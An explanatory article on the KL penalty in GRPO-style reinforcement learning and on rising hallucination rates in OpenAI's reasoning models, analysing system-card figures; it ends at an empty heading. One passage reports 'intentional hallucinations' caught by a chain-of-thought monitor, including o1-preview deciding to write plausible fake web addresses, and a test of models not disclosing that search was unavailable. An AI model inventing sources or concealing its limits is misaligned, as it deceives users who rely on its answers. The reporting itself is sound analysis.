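# Dropping the KL penalty in reasoning-model reinforcement learning and rising hallucination rates

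## What are the KL penalty and the hallucination rate?

Developers train a large language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, and most of what it can later recall about the world comes from this stage. Later stages shape its behaviour, including reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scoring rule grades them, and training makes the well-graded answers more likely. Developers have relied heavily on reinforcement learning for reasoning models, which write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they give a final answer.

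Reinforcement learning can change a model a great deal, and the standard recipe long included a KL penalty to discourage the model from moving far from its starting point. The penalty is named after Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Many recipes for reasoning models now shrink it or leave it out. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that two of its reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, gave more false answers about people than the older o1 did. Weakening the penalty may make models less accurate about facts. Nobody outside OpenAI appears to know whether o3's training had a KL penalty, so this idea needs testing on other models, which first requires exact definitions of the KL penalty and the hallucination rate.

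### Training on answers that a program can check

Some questions have answers that a program can grade. It can compare the result of a maths problem with the known solution, or run a piece of code against test cases. The field calls the model under training the policy, meaning a probability distribution over possible outputs, and one round of training goes roughly like this:

1. The policy writes several answers to each question in a batch.
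2. The program scores each answer. *DAPO* (2025), a published recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University that drops the KL penalty, gives 1 for a final answer equivalent to the known one and −1 for anything else. This is an outcome-only reward, since the reasoning before the final answer has no effect on the score.
3. The procedure compares each answer's score with the scores of the other answers to the same question.
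4. It adjusts the model's weights so that the tokens (words or fragments of words) in the better answers become more probable and those in the worse answers less probable. The next round starts with fresh answers from the updated policy.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind most open reasoning models, is named for the comparison in step 3. It first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on a mathematics model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), needs a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate what score to expect. GRPO uses the group's average score instead. *DeepSeekMath* scored answers with a learned reward model. Later reasoning recipes kept GRPO but replaced the reward model with an answer-checker.

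### The GRPO objective

For a question $q$, the policy writes a group of $G$ answers $o_1, \dots, o_G$. For each token $t$ of each answer, the objective contains the quantity

$$
J_{i,t}(\theta)=\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}]
$$

Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to maximize the average of this quantity, taken first over the tokens of each answer, then over the $G$ answers and over the questions. The formula combines the advantage $A_i$, the clipped ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ and the KL penalty, which is weighted by the KL coefficient $\beta$. Setting $\beta$ to zero removes the KL penalty and leaves the rest unchanged.

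The advantage is the answer's score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the policy writes eight answers, and the two correct ones score 1 and the rest 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, so each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about 1.73, and each wrong one −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. (Scoring wrong answers −1 gives the same advantages, because the normalisation removes any shift or change of scale.) Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage, so a false statement in the middle of a chain of thought is reinforced as much as the rest if the final answer is correct. When all eight answers are correct, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero and the reward has no influence on that question, although the KL penalty, if there is one, still does.

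The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability that the current policy gives to a token, divided by its probability under $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$, the version of the policy that generated the answers. The two can differ because a training run often makes several updates from one batch of answers. Clipping keeps those updates from going too far by removing the incentive to move the ratio outside the interval from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$, as *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) describes it. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and a positive advantage, a ratio of 1.5 adds no more to the objective than a ratio of 1.2. The minimum in the formula makes clipping one-sided. If the advantage is negative and the ratio has risen to 1.5, the formula uses the unclipped ratio, which pushes the token's probability back down.

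Clipping limits how much the policy can change in each round, but it doesn't keep the policy close to the starting model. *DAPO* gives the example of a token with probability 0.01, which can rise only to 0.012 before the clip takes effect. But the next round has a new $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$, so the limit moves too. Twenty-five rounds of growth by a factor of 1.2, each within the limit, would raise the token's probability from 1% to about 95%. Clipping had even less effect in DeepSeek's own run because the researchers made only one update after each batch of answers. At that update, the current and old policies are still the same model, so the ratio is 1.

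Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) point out in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that PPO's clipping, by limiting each step, also makes the policy diverge much more slowly from the initial policy. Without a KL penalty, the divergence in their runs still grew approximately with the square of the number of steps. A recipe that drops the penalty therefore still slows the drift through clipping, but has no term that holds the policy near its starting point.

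### KL divergence, and where training measures it

For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same outcomes, the KL divergence is

$$
D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}
$$

The KL divergence between two distributions $P$ and $Q$ is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. In the penalty, $P$ is the policy and $Q$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy, usually from before reinforcement learning.

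In a simplified example, a model is asked for the birth year of an obscure chemist and can output only a year or "I don't know". The reference model produces each output half the time, while the trained policy names a year 90% of the time. The divergence is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.5)+0.1\ln(0.1/0.5)$, or about 0.37 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). Swapping the two models gives 0.51. This asymmetry is one reason KL divergence is not formally a distance, although practitioners call it one, as Lambert (2026) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

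The direction of the KL divergence affects what the penalty discourages. Lambert explains that with the policy first, the penalty is large where the policy puts substantial probability on outputs that are unlikely under the reference model. Making a rare output common therefore adds more to the penalty than making a common output nearly certain. If the reference model named a year 1% of the time and the policy does so half the time, the divergence is 1.61. If the reference model named a year half the time and the policy does so 99% of the time, the divergence is only 0.64.

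With real text nobody can add up the sum, since the number of possible outputs is astronomical. Training code estimates it from the answers that the policy has just written. The simplest estimate for a token is the log-probability under the policy minus the log-probability under the reference model. In PPO-style training on human preferences, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward model's score usually arrives at the end of an answer, while the KL charge falls on each token along the way. GRPO takes the penalty out of the reward and puts it directly into the objective, with a different estimate:

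$$
\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-1
$$

This is never negative, whereas the simple difference can be. In the chemist example, a sampled year contributes 0.14 and a sampled "I don't know" contributes 2.39. Their average, weighted by 0.9 and 0.1, is 0.37, the same as the exact sum.

The KL penalty is computed on text that the policy samples in response to prompts from the training set. If those prompts are all maths problems, the penalty measures drift only on maths problems. A change to the weights that altered the answer about the chemist but left the maths text the same would not increase the penalty. Experiments are needed to show whether a real network separates the two so cleanly.

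How closely the penalty ties the policy to the original model also depends on $\beta$ and on the choice of reference model. *DeepSeekMath* uses a $\beta$ of 0.04. It also describes an iterative variant that replaces the reference model with the current policy at the start of each iteration, so the penalty no longer measures the distance from the original model. Models "trained with a KL penalty" can therefore be kept close to their original models to rather different degrees.

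### What the penalty was for

The KL penalty came into language-model training along with rewards learned from people. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) had labellers pick the best of four continuations or summaries, fitted a reward model to those choices, and then trained a version of GPT-2 to score well on the reward model. The reward model is a stand-in for human judgement, and its scores are meaningful only for text similar to what it was trained on. A policy trained to raise the score can end up producing strange text that the reward model rates highly. One purpose of the KL term was therefore to keep the policy close to the range where the reward model is valid. Ziegler and colleagues also wanted it to preserve some variety in the output and, in their style tasks, to keep the text coherent and on topic, since the labellers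 judged only style.

Without the KL penalty, a policy rewarded by a classifier for positive sentiment produced strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". An entropy bonus, which rewards only variety, also produced gibberish. In another case, a bug flipped the sign of the reward but left the pull towards natural language in place, and the model ended up writing fluent, sexually explicit text whatever the prompt. The KL term kept the text fluent but did not ensure that its content was good, so it may not ensure factual accuracy either.

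Gao and colleagues later measured the exploitation directly. They used a large reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its scores, and optimised policies against the smaller ones. The large model's score rose at first and then fell, while the policy kept diverging from its starting point. For a given divergence, the large model's score was the same with or without a KL penalty, so the penalty worked like stopping the training earlier. They warn that this result could be sensitive to the training settings, and the experiment measured preference scores, not factual recall. If something similar held for factual recall, the number of training steps would matter as much as the penalty, and a comparison that let both vary would be hard to interpret.

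A policy has far less room to exploit a program that checks its final answer against the known solution than to exploit a learned reward model. The original reason for the KL penalty is therefore weaker when such a program provides the reward. Wolfe observes in *GRPO++* that developers frequently omit the penalty when they train reasoning models.

### Counting false answers

Sources compute the hallucination rate in different ways. Suppose two models take a test of 100 factual questions, each with a known answer. On each question, a model can answer correctly, answer falsely, or abstain (decline to answer), for instance by saying "I don't know".

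| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50 | 65 |
| False answers | 30 | 35 |
| Abstentions | 20 | 0 |
| Accuracy (correct, of all questions) | 50% | 65% |
| Abstention rate (declined, of all questions) | 20% | 0% |
| Attempt rate (answered at all, of all questions) | 80% | 100% |
| Hallucination rate (false, of all questions) | 30% | 35% |
| Error rate among attempts (false, of attempted questions) | 37.5% | 35% |

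Model B is more accurate than Model A, but which one hallucinates more depends on the measure. Model B gives more false answers, so it has the higher hallucination rate over all questions. Model A has the higher error rate among attempts, because a larger share of the answers it gives are false.

The hallucination rate over all questions equals the attempt rate times the error rate among attempts: for Model A, 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.3. It can therefore rise because a model has lost or garbled knowledge, or because the model now answers questions that it used to decline. These are different faults with different remedies, and a test that publishes only accuracy and hallucination rate separates them only if the reader does the subtraction. (Accuracy, hallucination rate and abstention rate add up to 100%, provided that the graders put every response into one of the three classes.)

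Tests also differ in the kind of falsehood they measure. PersonQA, OpenAI's unpublished test of facts about people, and SimpleQA, its public set of about four thousand short factual questions, measure false recall, because the model must answer from what it learned in training without consulting documents. Other tests use questions that have no answer, such as those about a person who never existed or those missing a necessary fact. The only correct response to these is to abstain. On a test made up entirely of such questions, every attempt is wrong, so the error rate among attempts is always 100% and the useful measure is the attempt rate.

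Tests of summarisation instead measure whether the source text supports each statement in the summary, so a summary can pass while repeating the source's mistakes and can fail for adding a true fact that the source lacks. Ziegler and colleagues checked summaries of 30 news articles for unsupported statements. GPT-2 with no further training wrote 6 summaries that made only supported statements, while the version trained by reinforcement learning on human preferences, with a KL penalty, wrote 29. The trained version improved largely by copying, taking 98% of its sentences on news articles whole from the source. Copying made its summaries more faithful, but it doesn't help a model that has to produce a chemist's birth year from memory. The researchers also didn't run the summarisation task without the KL penalty, so the gain can't be credited to the penalty.

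For o3, the concern is false recall. The cleanest way to test the guess that dropping the KL penalty increases hallucination would be to train two copies of a model with the same questions, reward and number of steps, but set the penalty's coefficient, $\beta$, to zero in one of them. The comparison would show whether the copy without the penalty gives false answers to a larger share of all questions. If it does, the next step would be to check whether it recalls fewer facts or only declines to answer less often.

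## What did OpenAI report for o3, o4-mini and their successors?

The figures that raised the concern about o3 come from a system card, the technical and safety report that OpenAI publishes with a major model. In its card of 16 April 2025 for o3 and the smaller o4-mini, OpenAI (2025) compared both models with o1 on two tests:

| Test | Measure | o3 | o4-mini | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | Accuracy | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
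| PersonQA | Hallucination rate | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| SimpleQA | Accuracy | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| SimpleQA | Hallucination rate | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.44 |

On PersonQA, o3 gave more correct answers than o1 and about twice as many false ones. o4-mini gave fewer correct answers than o1 and three times as many false ones. o3 and o1 were much closer on SimpleQA, where they differed by two percentage points in accuracy and seven in hallucination rate.

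OpenAI doesn't give a denominator for either measure. It describes both tests as measuring accuracy on attempted answers, but o1's two SimpleQA figures add up to 0.91, and shares of attempted answers would add up to 1. Both figures are therefore probably shares of all questions, with o1 leaving the other 9% unanswered. This interpretation also fits the PersonQA and SimpleQA figures in OpenAI's earlier system cards.

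The card's hallucination section also doesn't mention whether the models could browse the web, as o3 can in ordinary use. Presumably they couldn't, since a model with web access should answer well over half of short factual questions correctly.

OpenAI seems to have added the SimpleQA results after the release. The programmer Simon Willison quoted the hallucination passage in a wording that names only PersonQA. OpenAI certainly revised the card elsewhere, because a later section carries a note that it was new on 24 April. (The OpenAI web copy of the card has the wrong publication date, 1 March 2024, which would put o3 six months before the first o1 card.)

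### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI says that o4-mini's result is expected, because smaller models know less about the world and tend to hallucinate more. It says that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", and so makes more correct claims and more false ones. OpenAI calls this effect minor on SimpleQA and more pronounced on PersonQA, and says that finding the cause will take more research.

OpenAI's remark about o3 describes the numbers without explaining them. It is compatible with a model making more claims because a weaker KL penalty let it drift away from saying "I don't know", because its reward favoured guessing, or because it had more training.

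The remark about o4-mini only partly explains why it hallucinates. A model that knows less can still decline to answer, and an earlier small model from OpenAI mostly did.

### The cards before o3

OpenAI (2024) reported PersonQA results in the o1 card of 5 December 2024, and OpenAI (2025) reported o3-mini's in a card of 31 January 2025. The first five rows below come from the December card:

| Model | PersonQA accuracy | PersonQA hallucination rate | SimpleQA accuracy | SimpleQA hallucination rate |
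|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| o1-preview | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| o1 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| o1-mini | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.60 |
| o3-mini | 0.217 | 0.148 | not given | not given |

The reasoning models had lower hallucination rates on both tests than the chat models OpenAI paired them with, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which don't write a long chain of thought before answering. OpenAI says it trained o1, like o3, with large-scale reinforcement learning, so that kind of training doesn't always push the hallucination rate above a chat model's. The rise from o1 to o3 must therefore come from something that differed between those two models, which could include the amount of training. Comparing o1 with a chat model is weaker evidence than comparing it with its own starting model, but OpenAI hasn't published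 results for that model.

o3-mini's 14.8% is the lowest PersonQA hallucination rate in any of these cards, and on its own it makes o3-mini look like the most reliable model of the lot. But o3-mini also got only 21.7% of the questions right, which means that it left nearly two thirds of them unanswered. OpenAI summed up its performance as "on par or better than GPT-4o and o1-mini". That is true of the hallucination rate. On accuracy, o3-mini was behind even GPT-4o-mini, which scored 28.4%.

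Three months later, o4-mini got 36% of the questions right and 48% wrong. That is 14 more right answers and 33 more wrong ones per hundred questions than o3-mini gave, a bigger change than from o1 to o3. Both o3-mini and o4-mini are small models, so OpenAI's point about size can't explain the difference between them.

The o1 figures also changed between cards. At its December launch, o1 had a PersonQA accuracy of 0.55 and a hallucination rate of 0.20, while the April card gives 0.47 and 0.16. OpenAI notes in that card that its comparison values come from the latest versions of live models and may differ from those at launch. Compared with the April figures for o1, o3 has double the hallucination rate and is 12 points more accurate. Compared with the December figures, its hallucination rate is 1.65 times as high and it is only 4 points more accurate.

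### Other signs of guessing in the o-series

In the first card of the series, dated 12 September 2024, OpenAI (2024) used SimpleQA and two tests that it had dropped by December. One of these, BirthdayFacts, asks for someone's birthday and counts wrong guesses. o1-preview guessed wrong 32% of the time, compared with 45% for GPT-4o, and o1-mini guessed wrong 24% of the time, compared with 69% for GPT-4o-mini.

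The other test asked for open-ended text, such as a short biography, and checked the facts against Wikipedia. o1-preview averaged 0.78 incorrect statements, almost the same as GPT-4o's 0.82. The scores may be close because a model can't easily avoid making claims when asked for a biography, whereas it can decline to name a birthday.

OpenAI also relayed anecdotal reports that o1-preview and o1-mini hallucinated more than the GPT-4o models, contrary to its own results. Its red-teamers, outside experts who probe a model for faults, found o1-preview more convincing than GPT-4o in some fields because its answers were more detailed. Users may well see more errors in more detailed answers, even if the model does better on short questions.

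OpenAI's o-series models sometimes made false statements despite having the information they needed to abstain, so failures of memory don't explain all of their false statements. OpenAI had GPT-4o read the chains of thought and answers for about 100,000 synthetic prompts and flag signs of deception. It flagged 0.38% of o1-preview's responses as "intentional hallucinations", where the chain of thought contained evidence that the model was making the information up. Most of these were responses to requests for references that the model couldn't look up. In one, the chain of thought noted that the model couldn't retrieve real web addresses and should write plausible ones instead. For o1, OpenAI reported a rate of 0.04% in the December card. These rates are of little use for interpreting the PersonQA results, since the monitor catches an invention only when the chain of thought reveals it.

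The bias test BBQ also measures abstention, because some of its questions are ambiguous and the correct choice is "Unknown". GPT-4o got 97% of these right, o1-preview 63% and o1 96%. In the April card, OpenAI reports 94% for o3 and 82% for o4-mini. So whatever made o3 answer more questions about people hardly affected how often it picked "Unknown" from a list. The comparison is limited, because BBQ supplies the relevant text and offers "Unknown" as an option, whereas on PersonQA a model has to abstain unprompted.

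### From GPT-5 to GPT-6

OpenAI later moved from short factual questions towards tests modelled on real conversations. The GPT-5 generation is an example. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* introduced GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, and the website Aigazine gives these figures from the new card, for the reasoning version of each model:

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error |
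|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

Both rates rose from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 and then fell. These numbers are second-hand and deserve some caution. Aigazine describes the improvement as roughly 30 to 40 percent, which fits the 34% fall in flawed responses since GPT-5.1, but the fall since GPT-5 is only 21%.

The first column gives a share of claims, many of which would be easy, while PersonQA's rate is a share of questions chosen to draw out false answers, so the figures don't show that GPT-5 hallucinated thirty times less than o3. The unit makes a large difference even within one test. If each claim had an independent 0.8% chance of being wrong, a response containing ten claims would have a nearly 8% chance of containing at least one error. An AI model with web access did the grading, but that doesn't show whether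 the models under test could browse too.

By September 2026, OpenAI had dropped PersonQA and SimpleQA from the hallucination section of its flagship system card. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, has a single hallucination test, built from ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error. OpenAI measured how often a response contained any error and how often it repeated the flagged error. Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on both measures, and improved most at the settings that allow the least reasoning. OpenAI shows the rates only in a chart and doesn't state whether the models could browse.

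OpenAI therefore stopped using PersonQA for its flagship models sometime between April 2025 and September 2026, and Astra's results can't be compared with o3's 0.33. OpenAI warns that error rates on the test should be much higher than in everyday use, because OpenAI chose cases that tend to produce hallucinations.

The selection may also favour newer models. Suppose an old model and a new one each get 10% of questions wrong, but not the same 10%. A test made up of the old model's flagged errors would make the new one look far better, although the two are equally reliable overall. OpenAI doesn't say how many of the flagged conversations came from GPT-5.6 Sol, so it's hard to know how much of Astra's lead this could explain.

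One of the card's alignment tests comes closer to measuring abstention. OpenAI gave the models tasks that would normally need a web search, made the search tool unavailable, and counted how often the final message did not disclose that search was unavailable. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed this test ten times as often as Astra.

For smaller models, OpenAI has kept the test based on flagged errors. It is the only hallucination test listed in the contents of both OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update of 7 October, and its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra and was published on 26 October.

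Error rates rose again at the end of that month. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to make it briefer and less flattering. The version of 29 October had higher factual error rates than the version of 7 October on all six of OpenAI's measures, though still lower than GPT-5.6 Luna's. OpenAI again gave the rates only in a chart. On a set of health questions, the average answer became about 12% shorter, so the extra errors probably don't come from the model saying more, which was how OpenAI explained o3's errors. An update aimed at tone can evidently change factual accuracy too. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated 17 November.

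### What OpenAI has disclosed about training

OpenAI describes the o-series as "trained with large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought". It says this training teaches the models to refine their thinking, try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. It also names deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason through written safety rules before it answers, so the training had at least one aim besides getting checkable answers right. The card lists broad sources of data (public web pages, material from partners, and text from users, trainers and researchers) without quantities.

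The card doesn't identify the reinforcement-learning algorithm, explain how OpenAI scored the answers, or mention a KL penalty. The omission isn't evidence that OpenAI dropped the penalty, because the card also doesn't describe parts that all such training must have, including the reward. The o1 cards are no more specific.

The *OpenAI Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models gives OpenAI zero on disclosing the stages of o3's training and zero on describing the objective of each stage. OpenAI could have earned the second point by publishing a formula for the objective, which would have shown any KL penalty it contained. OpenAI also scored zero on naming any model from which o3 derives, so o1 and o3 may have started from different pretrained models with different knowledge of people. In that case, some of the gap between them on PersonQA could predate reinforcement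 learning.

In the same report, OpenAI answered the question about training stages by pointing to its launch post, which says that it had "pushed an additional order of magnitude in both training compute and inference-time reasoning" by scaling up reinforcement learning. If this means roughly ten times as much computation in the reinforcement-learning stage, o3 had far more training in which to drift from its starting point than its predecessor did, whatever its KL coefficient. Some of that computation may have gone into longer chains of thought rather than more updates. The amount of training alone could therefore explain some of the rise in hallucination.

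OpenAI's later descriptions give only slightly more detail. The Astra card's passage on reinforcement learning is nearly identical to the o3 card's. Elsewhere in the Astra card, OpenAI says that its training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions, which partly describes the rewards, but for a model more than a year newer than o3. *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* says that those two models used "similar methods" to Astra's.

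Outsiders can't fill the gap by measuring o3's drift themselves, because OpenAI has neither released o3's weights nor identified the model it started from.

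## Do OpenAI's figures compare like with like?

On PersonQA, o3's hallucination rate was about double o1's, but o3 also answered many more of the questions. If OpenAI's accuracy and hallucination rates are both shares of all questions, o1 attempted 63% of them (47% right plus 16% wrong) and o3 attempted 92%. On that reading, o1 was wrong on about 25% of the questions it attempted and o3 on about 36%, or about 1.4 times as often.

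The models also differ in ways unrelated to a KL penalty, and OpenAI has left out details of the tests that would help in judging the gap. Some of these confounds could account for several points of the gap, while others look too small to matter.

### How much of the rise comes from answering more

To split a change in the hallucination rate over all questions between its two factors, the attempt rate and the error rate among attempts, multiply the change in each by the average of the other:

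$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{answering more:}\quad & 0.29\times 0.306 = 0.089\\
\text{being wrong more often when answering:}\quad & 0.105\times 0.775 = 0.081
\end{aligned}
$$

Answering more questions and making more errors per attempt each account for about half of the 17-point rise in the hallucination rate from o1 to o3. The attempt rate rose by 0.29, which multiplied by the two models' average error rate among attempts, 0.306, gives about 9 points. The error rate among attempts rose by 0.105, which multiplied by the average attempt rate, 0.775, gives about 8 points. Using averages is only a convention. Answering more accounts for 7 points if o1's error rate is used instead, and 10 points if o3's is used.

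The same calculation on other pairs of OpenAI models gives these results:

| Test and models | Attempt rate | Error rate among attempts | Rise in false answers (points, of all questions) | From answering more | From more errors per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA, o1 (April figures) to o3 | 63% to 92% | 25% to 36% | 17 | 8.9 | 8.1 |
| PersonQA, o1 (December figures) to o3 | 75% to 92% | 27% to 36% | 13 | 5.3 | 7.7 |
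| SimpleQA, o1 to o3 | 91% to 100% | 48% to 51% | 7 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| PersonQA, o3-mini to o4-mini | 37% to 84% | 41% to 57% | 33 | 23.2 | 10.0 |

The small models show the effect of abstention most clearly. o3-mini declined to answer nearly two thirds of the PersonQA questions, while o4-mini declined 16%. That drop alone accounts for about 70% of the rise in false answers.

Even the higher error rate among attempts doesn't show that o3 has less factual knowledge than o1. A model that declines some questions presumably declines the hardest ones, so a model that also attempts those will have a higher error rate. Suppose o3 matched o1's result on every question o1 attempted. To reach its published totals, it would have to get 12 right and 17 wrong among the 37 questions per hundred that o1 declined, and leave the other 8 unanswered. It would be wrong on 59% of these extra attempts, which would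 raise its overall error rate among attempts to 36% even though it had lost no knowledge.

The totals are equally consistent with a worse explanation, in which o3 gives false answers to ten questions that o1 got right and correct answers to 22 that o1 didn't. Only results for individual questions could show which happened, and OpenAI hasn't published them.

Whether o3's behaviour is worse overall than o1's depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalised. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), the OpenAI paper that introduced SimpleQA, suggests a score that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −p for a wrong one. Per hundred PersonQA questions, o3 gives 12 more right answers than o1 and 17 more wrong ones, so the two models tie when p is 12/17, or about 0.71. o3 scores higher if p is lower. If p is 1, o1 leads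 by 31 points to 26. With the December figures for o1, o3 has only 4 more right answers and 13 more wrong ones, so the models tie when p is about 0.31.

Abstention can also change the hallucination rate greatly while accuracy hardly changes. In OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), o4-mini gets 24% of SimpleQA questions right and 75% wrong. Its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, gets 22% right and only 26% wrong, because it attempts about half of the questions, while o4-mini attempts nearly all of them. The hallucination rate over all questions fell by 49 points, and accuracy fell by 2 points.

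A comparison between companies shows the same thing. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on 1,000 cleaned-up SimpleQA questions. OpenAI's o3 attempted 99.3% of them and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 attempted 35.5%. When they answered, they were right about equally often, 52% for o3 and 54% for Opus 4. But o3 gave false answers to 48% of all questions and Opus 4 to 16%. o3 also got more than twice as many questions right, so Opus 4's lower rate of false answers doesn't mean it has more factual knowledge.

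### The missing denominators

This decomposition treats both PersonQA rates as shares of all questions, although OpenAI doesn't define its denominators. OpenAI's phrase "accuracy on attempted answers" fits o1's PersonQA figures even worse than o1's SimpleQA figures. If both PersonQA rates were shares of attempted answers, they should add up to about 1, but o1's accuracy of 0.47 and hallucination rate of 0.16 add up to only 0.63.

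For SimpleQA there is an outside check, since Wei and colleagues published the full breakdown for several models. They report that o1-mini got 8.1% of questions right, got 63.4% wrong and didn't attempt 28.5%. That makes 89% of its attempts wrong. In its September 2024 card, OpenAI gives o1-mini a SimpleQA hallucination rate of 0.60, which is close to the share of all questions and nowhere near the share of attempts. (GPT-4o is no use for this check, because it attempted 99% of the questions and the two shares are almost equal.)

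Nobody has published a similar breakdown for PersonQA. OpenAI defines the two metrics once for both tests, so the same denominator probably applies. If PersonQA's accuracy were instead a share of all questions and its hallucination rate a share of attempts, o1 would have attempted 56% of the questions and o3 88%, and the error rate among attempts would really have doubled. This reading is unlikely, but it would change the conclusion substantially.

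### Which o1, and which version of the test?

The later version of o1 in the April card attempted 63% of PersonQA questions, down from 75% in December, while its error rate among attempts changed little, from 27% to 25%. Using the later figures makes o3 look worse because the gap in false answers between o1 and o3 grows from 13 points to 17.

It isn't clear that o1 itself changed. Its SimpleQA figures are the same in both cards to two decimal places, which would be odd if an update had made it more cautious in general. OpenAI may have made o1 more reluctant to discuss people in particular. It may instead have revised PersonQA between the two cards, or copied the SimpleQA figures from the older card. Revising PersonQA would not undermine the April comparison as long as OpenAI ran both models on the same version, and its note about live models suggests that it did.

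SimpleQA results for the same models also differ between system cards. The August 2025 card for GPT-5 lists a hallucination rate of 0.46 for o3, down from 0.51 in April, and 0.75 for o4-mini, down from 0.79. GPT-4o's rate is 0.52, compared with 0.61 in the 2024 cards. Reported accuracy rose by 4 to 6 points for all three models.

Haas and colleagues also ran the original SimpleQA on the models that OpenAI sells to developers, and their results are much closer to OpenAI's older figures than to its August ones. They summarise each model with an F-score, which combines accuracy over all questions with accuracy on attempted questions, and nearly equals accuracy over all questions for a model that attempts almost everything. Their F-scores for o3, o4-mini and GPT-4o work out at about 50, 20.5 and 38.4. The corresponding accuracies were 49%, 20% and 38% in OpenAI's older cards, and 54%, 24% and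 44% in August. OpenAI may have changed its grader or prompt between the two sets of figures, or tested different versions of the models.

A model's SimpleQA hallucination rate can change by 4 or 5 points from one system card to the next, even though the model supposedly stayed the same. The gap between o1 and o3 on SimpleQA is only 7 points, so it deserves little weight unless OpenAI measured both models in the same way at about the same time. The PersonQA gap is too large to be explained by a change of that size. OpenAI has kept the same warning about comparison values in later cards, including the one for GPT-5.5 Instant.

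### Different models underneath

If o1 and o3 differ in size or started from different pretrained models, some of the gap between them predates reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini suggest how large this effect could be. In the December 2024 card, both attempted the same share of PersonQA questions, 80%, but GPT-4o was wrong on 37.5% of its attempts and GPT-4o-mini on 65%. This gap of 27 points is more than twice the one between o1 and o3.

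o1 and o3 are both large models, so a gap that wide between their starting points seems unlikely. A smaller one is plausible. On the cleaned-up SimpleQA, Haas and colleagues measured an accuracy of 39.8% for GPT-4.1 and 34.4% for GPT-4o, two chat models that OpenAI released about a year apart. If o3 started from a model with better recall, the base model would have lowered o3's error rate, and its training would have had to do more damage to produce the observed result. If o3's base model had worse recall of people, training would have less to answer for. o3's higher accuracy on both tests makes the first possibility more likely, but o3 also guesses more, and some guesses are right.

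The models' training data probably also end at different dates. The commentator Thompson (2024) gives October 2023 for o1, and OpenAI's April card gives no date for o3. This should hardly matter on SimpleQA, because Wei and colleagues required every question to be answerable as of 31 December 2023, and few questions can depend on the last two months of that year. PersonQA could be more sensitive. A later cutoff would give o3 more material about recent public figures, which should help it. It could also lower o3's score if, for example, someone has remarried since OpenAI compiled the answers and the answer key still lists the earlier spouse. Neither effect seems likely to produce 17 extra false answers per hundred.

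### Declining for reasons other than ignorance

A model can decline a question about a person because it doesn't know the answer or because it treats the answer as private. Either kind of refusal lowers the attempt rate, and it also lowers the hallucination rate over all questions if the model would otherwise have answered falsely. In OpenAI's (2025) safety tests of Anthropic's models, Claude Sonnet 4 refused on privacy grounds to say where the Indian YouTuber Dhruv Rathee got married, while Claude Opus 4 correctly named the building.

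If o1 refused more readily than o3 on privacy grounds, part of the rise in attempts would reflect a change in refusal behavior rather than in how well o3 judges what it knows. The safety results in OpenAI's April card are weak evidence against this. On harmless requests that touch on safety topics, o1 complied 86% of the time and o3 84%. o3 was also slightly better at withholding sensitive personal data and more likely to refuse to identify people in photographs when users tried to trick it. None of those tests involves questions like the birth date of a minor politician, so they can't rule out the explanation, but they make a general loosening of refusals an unlikely cause of 29 extra attempts per hundred questions.

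### Browsing and reasoning effort

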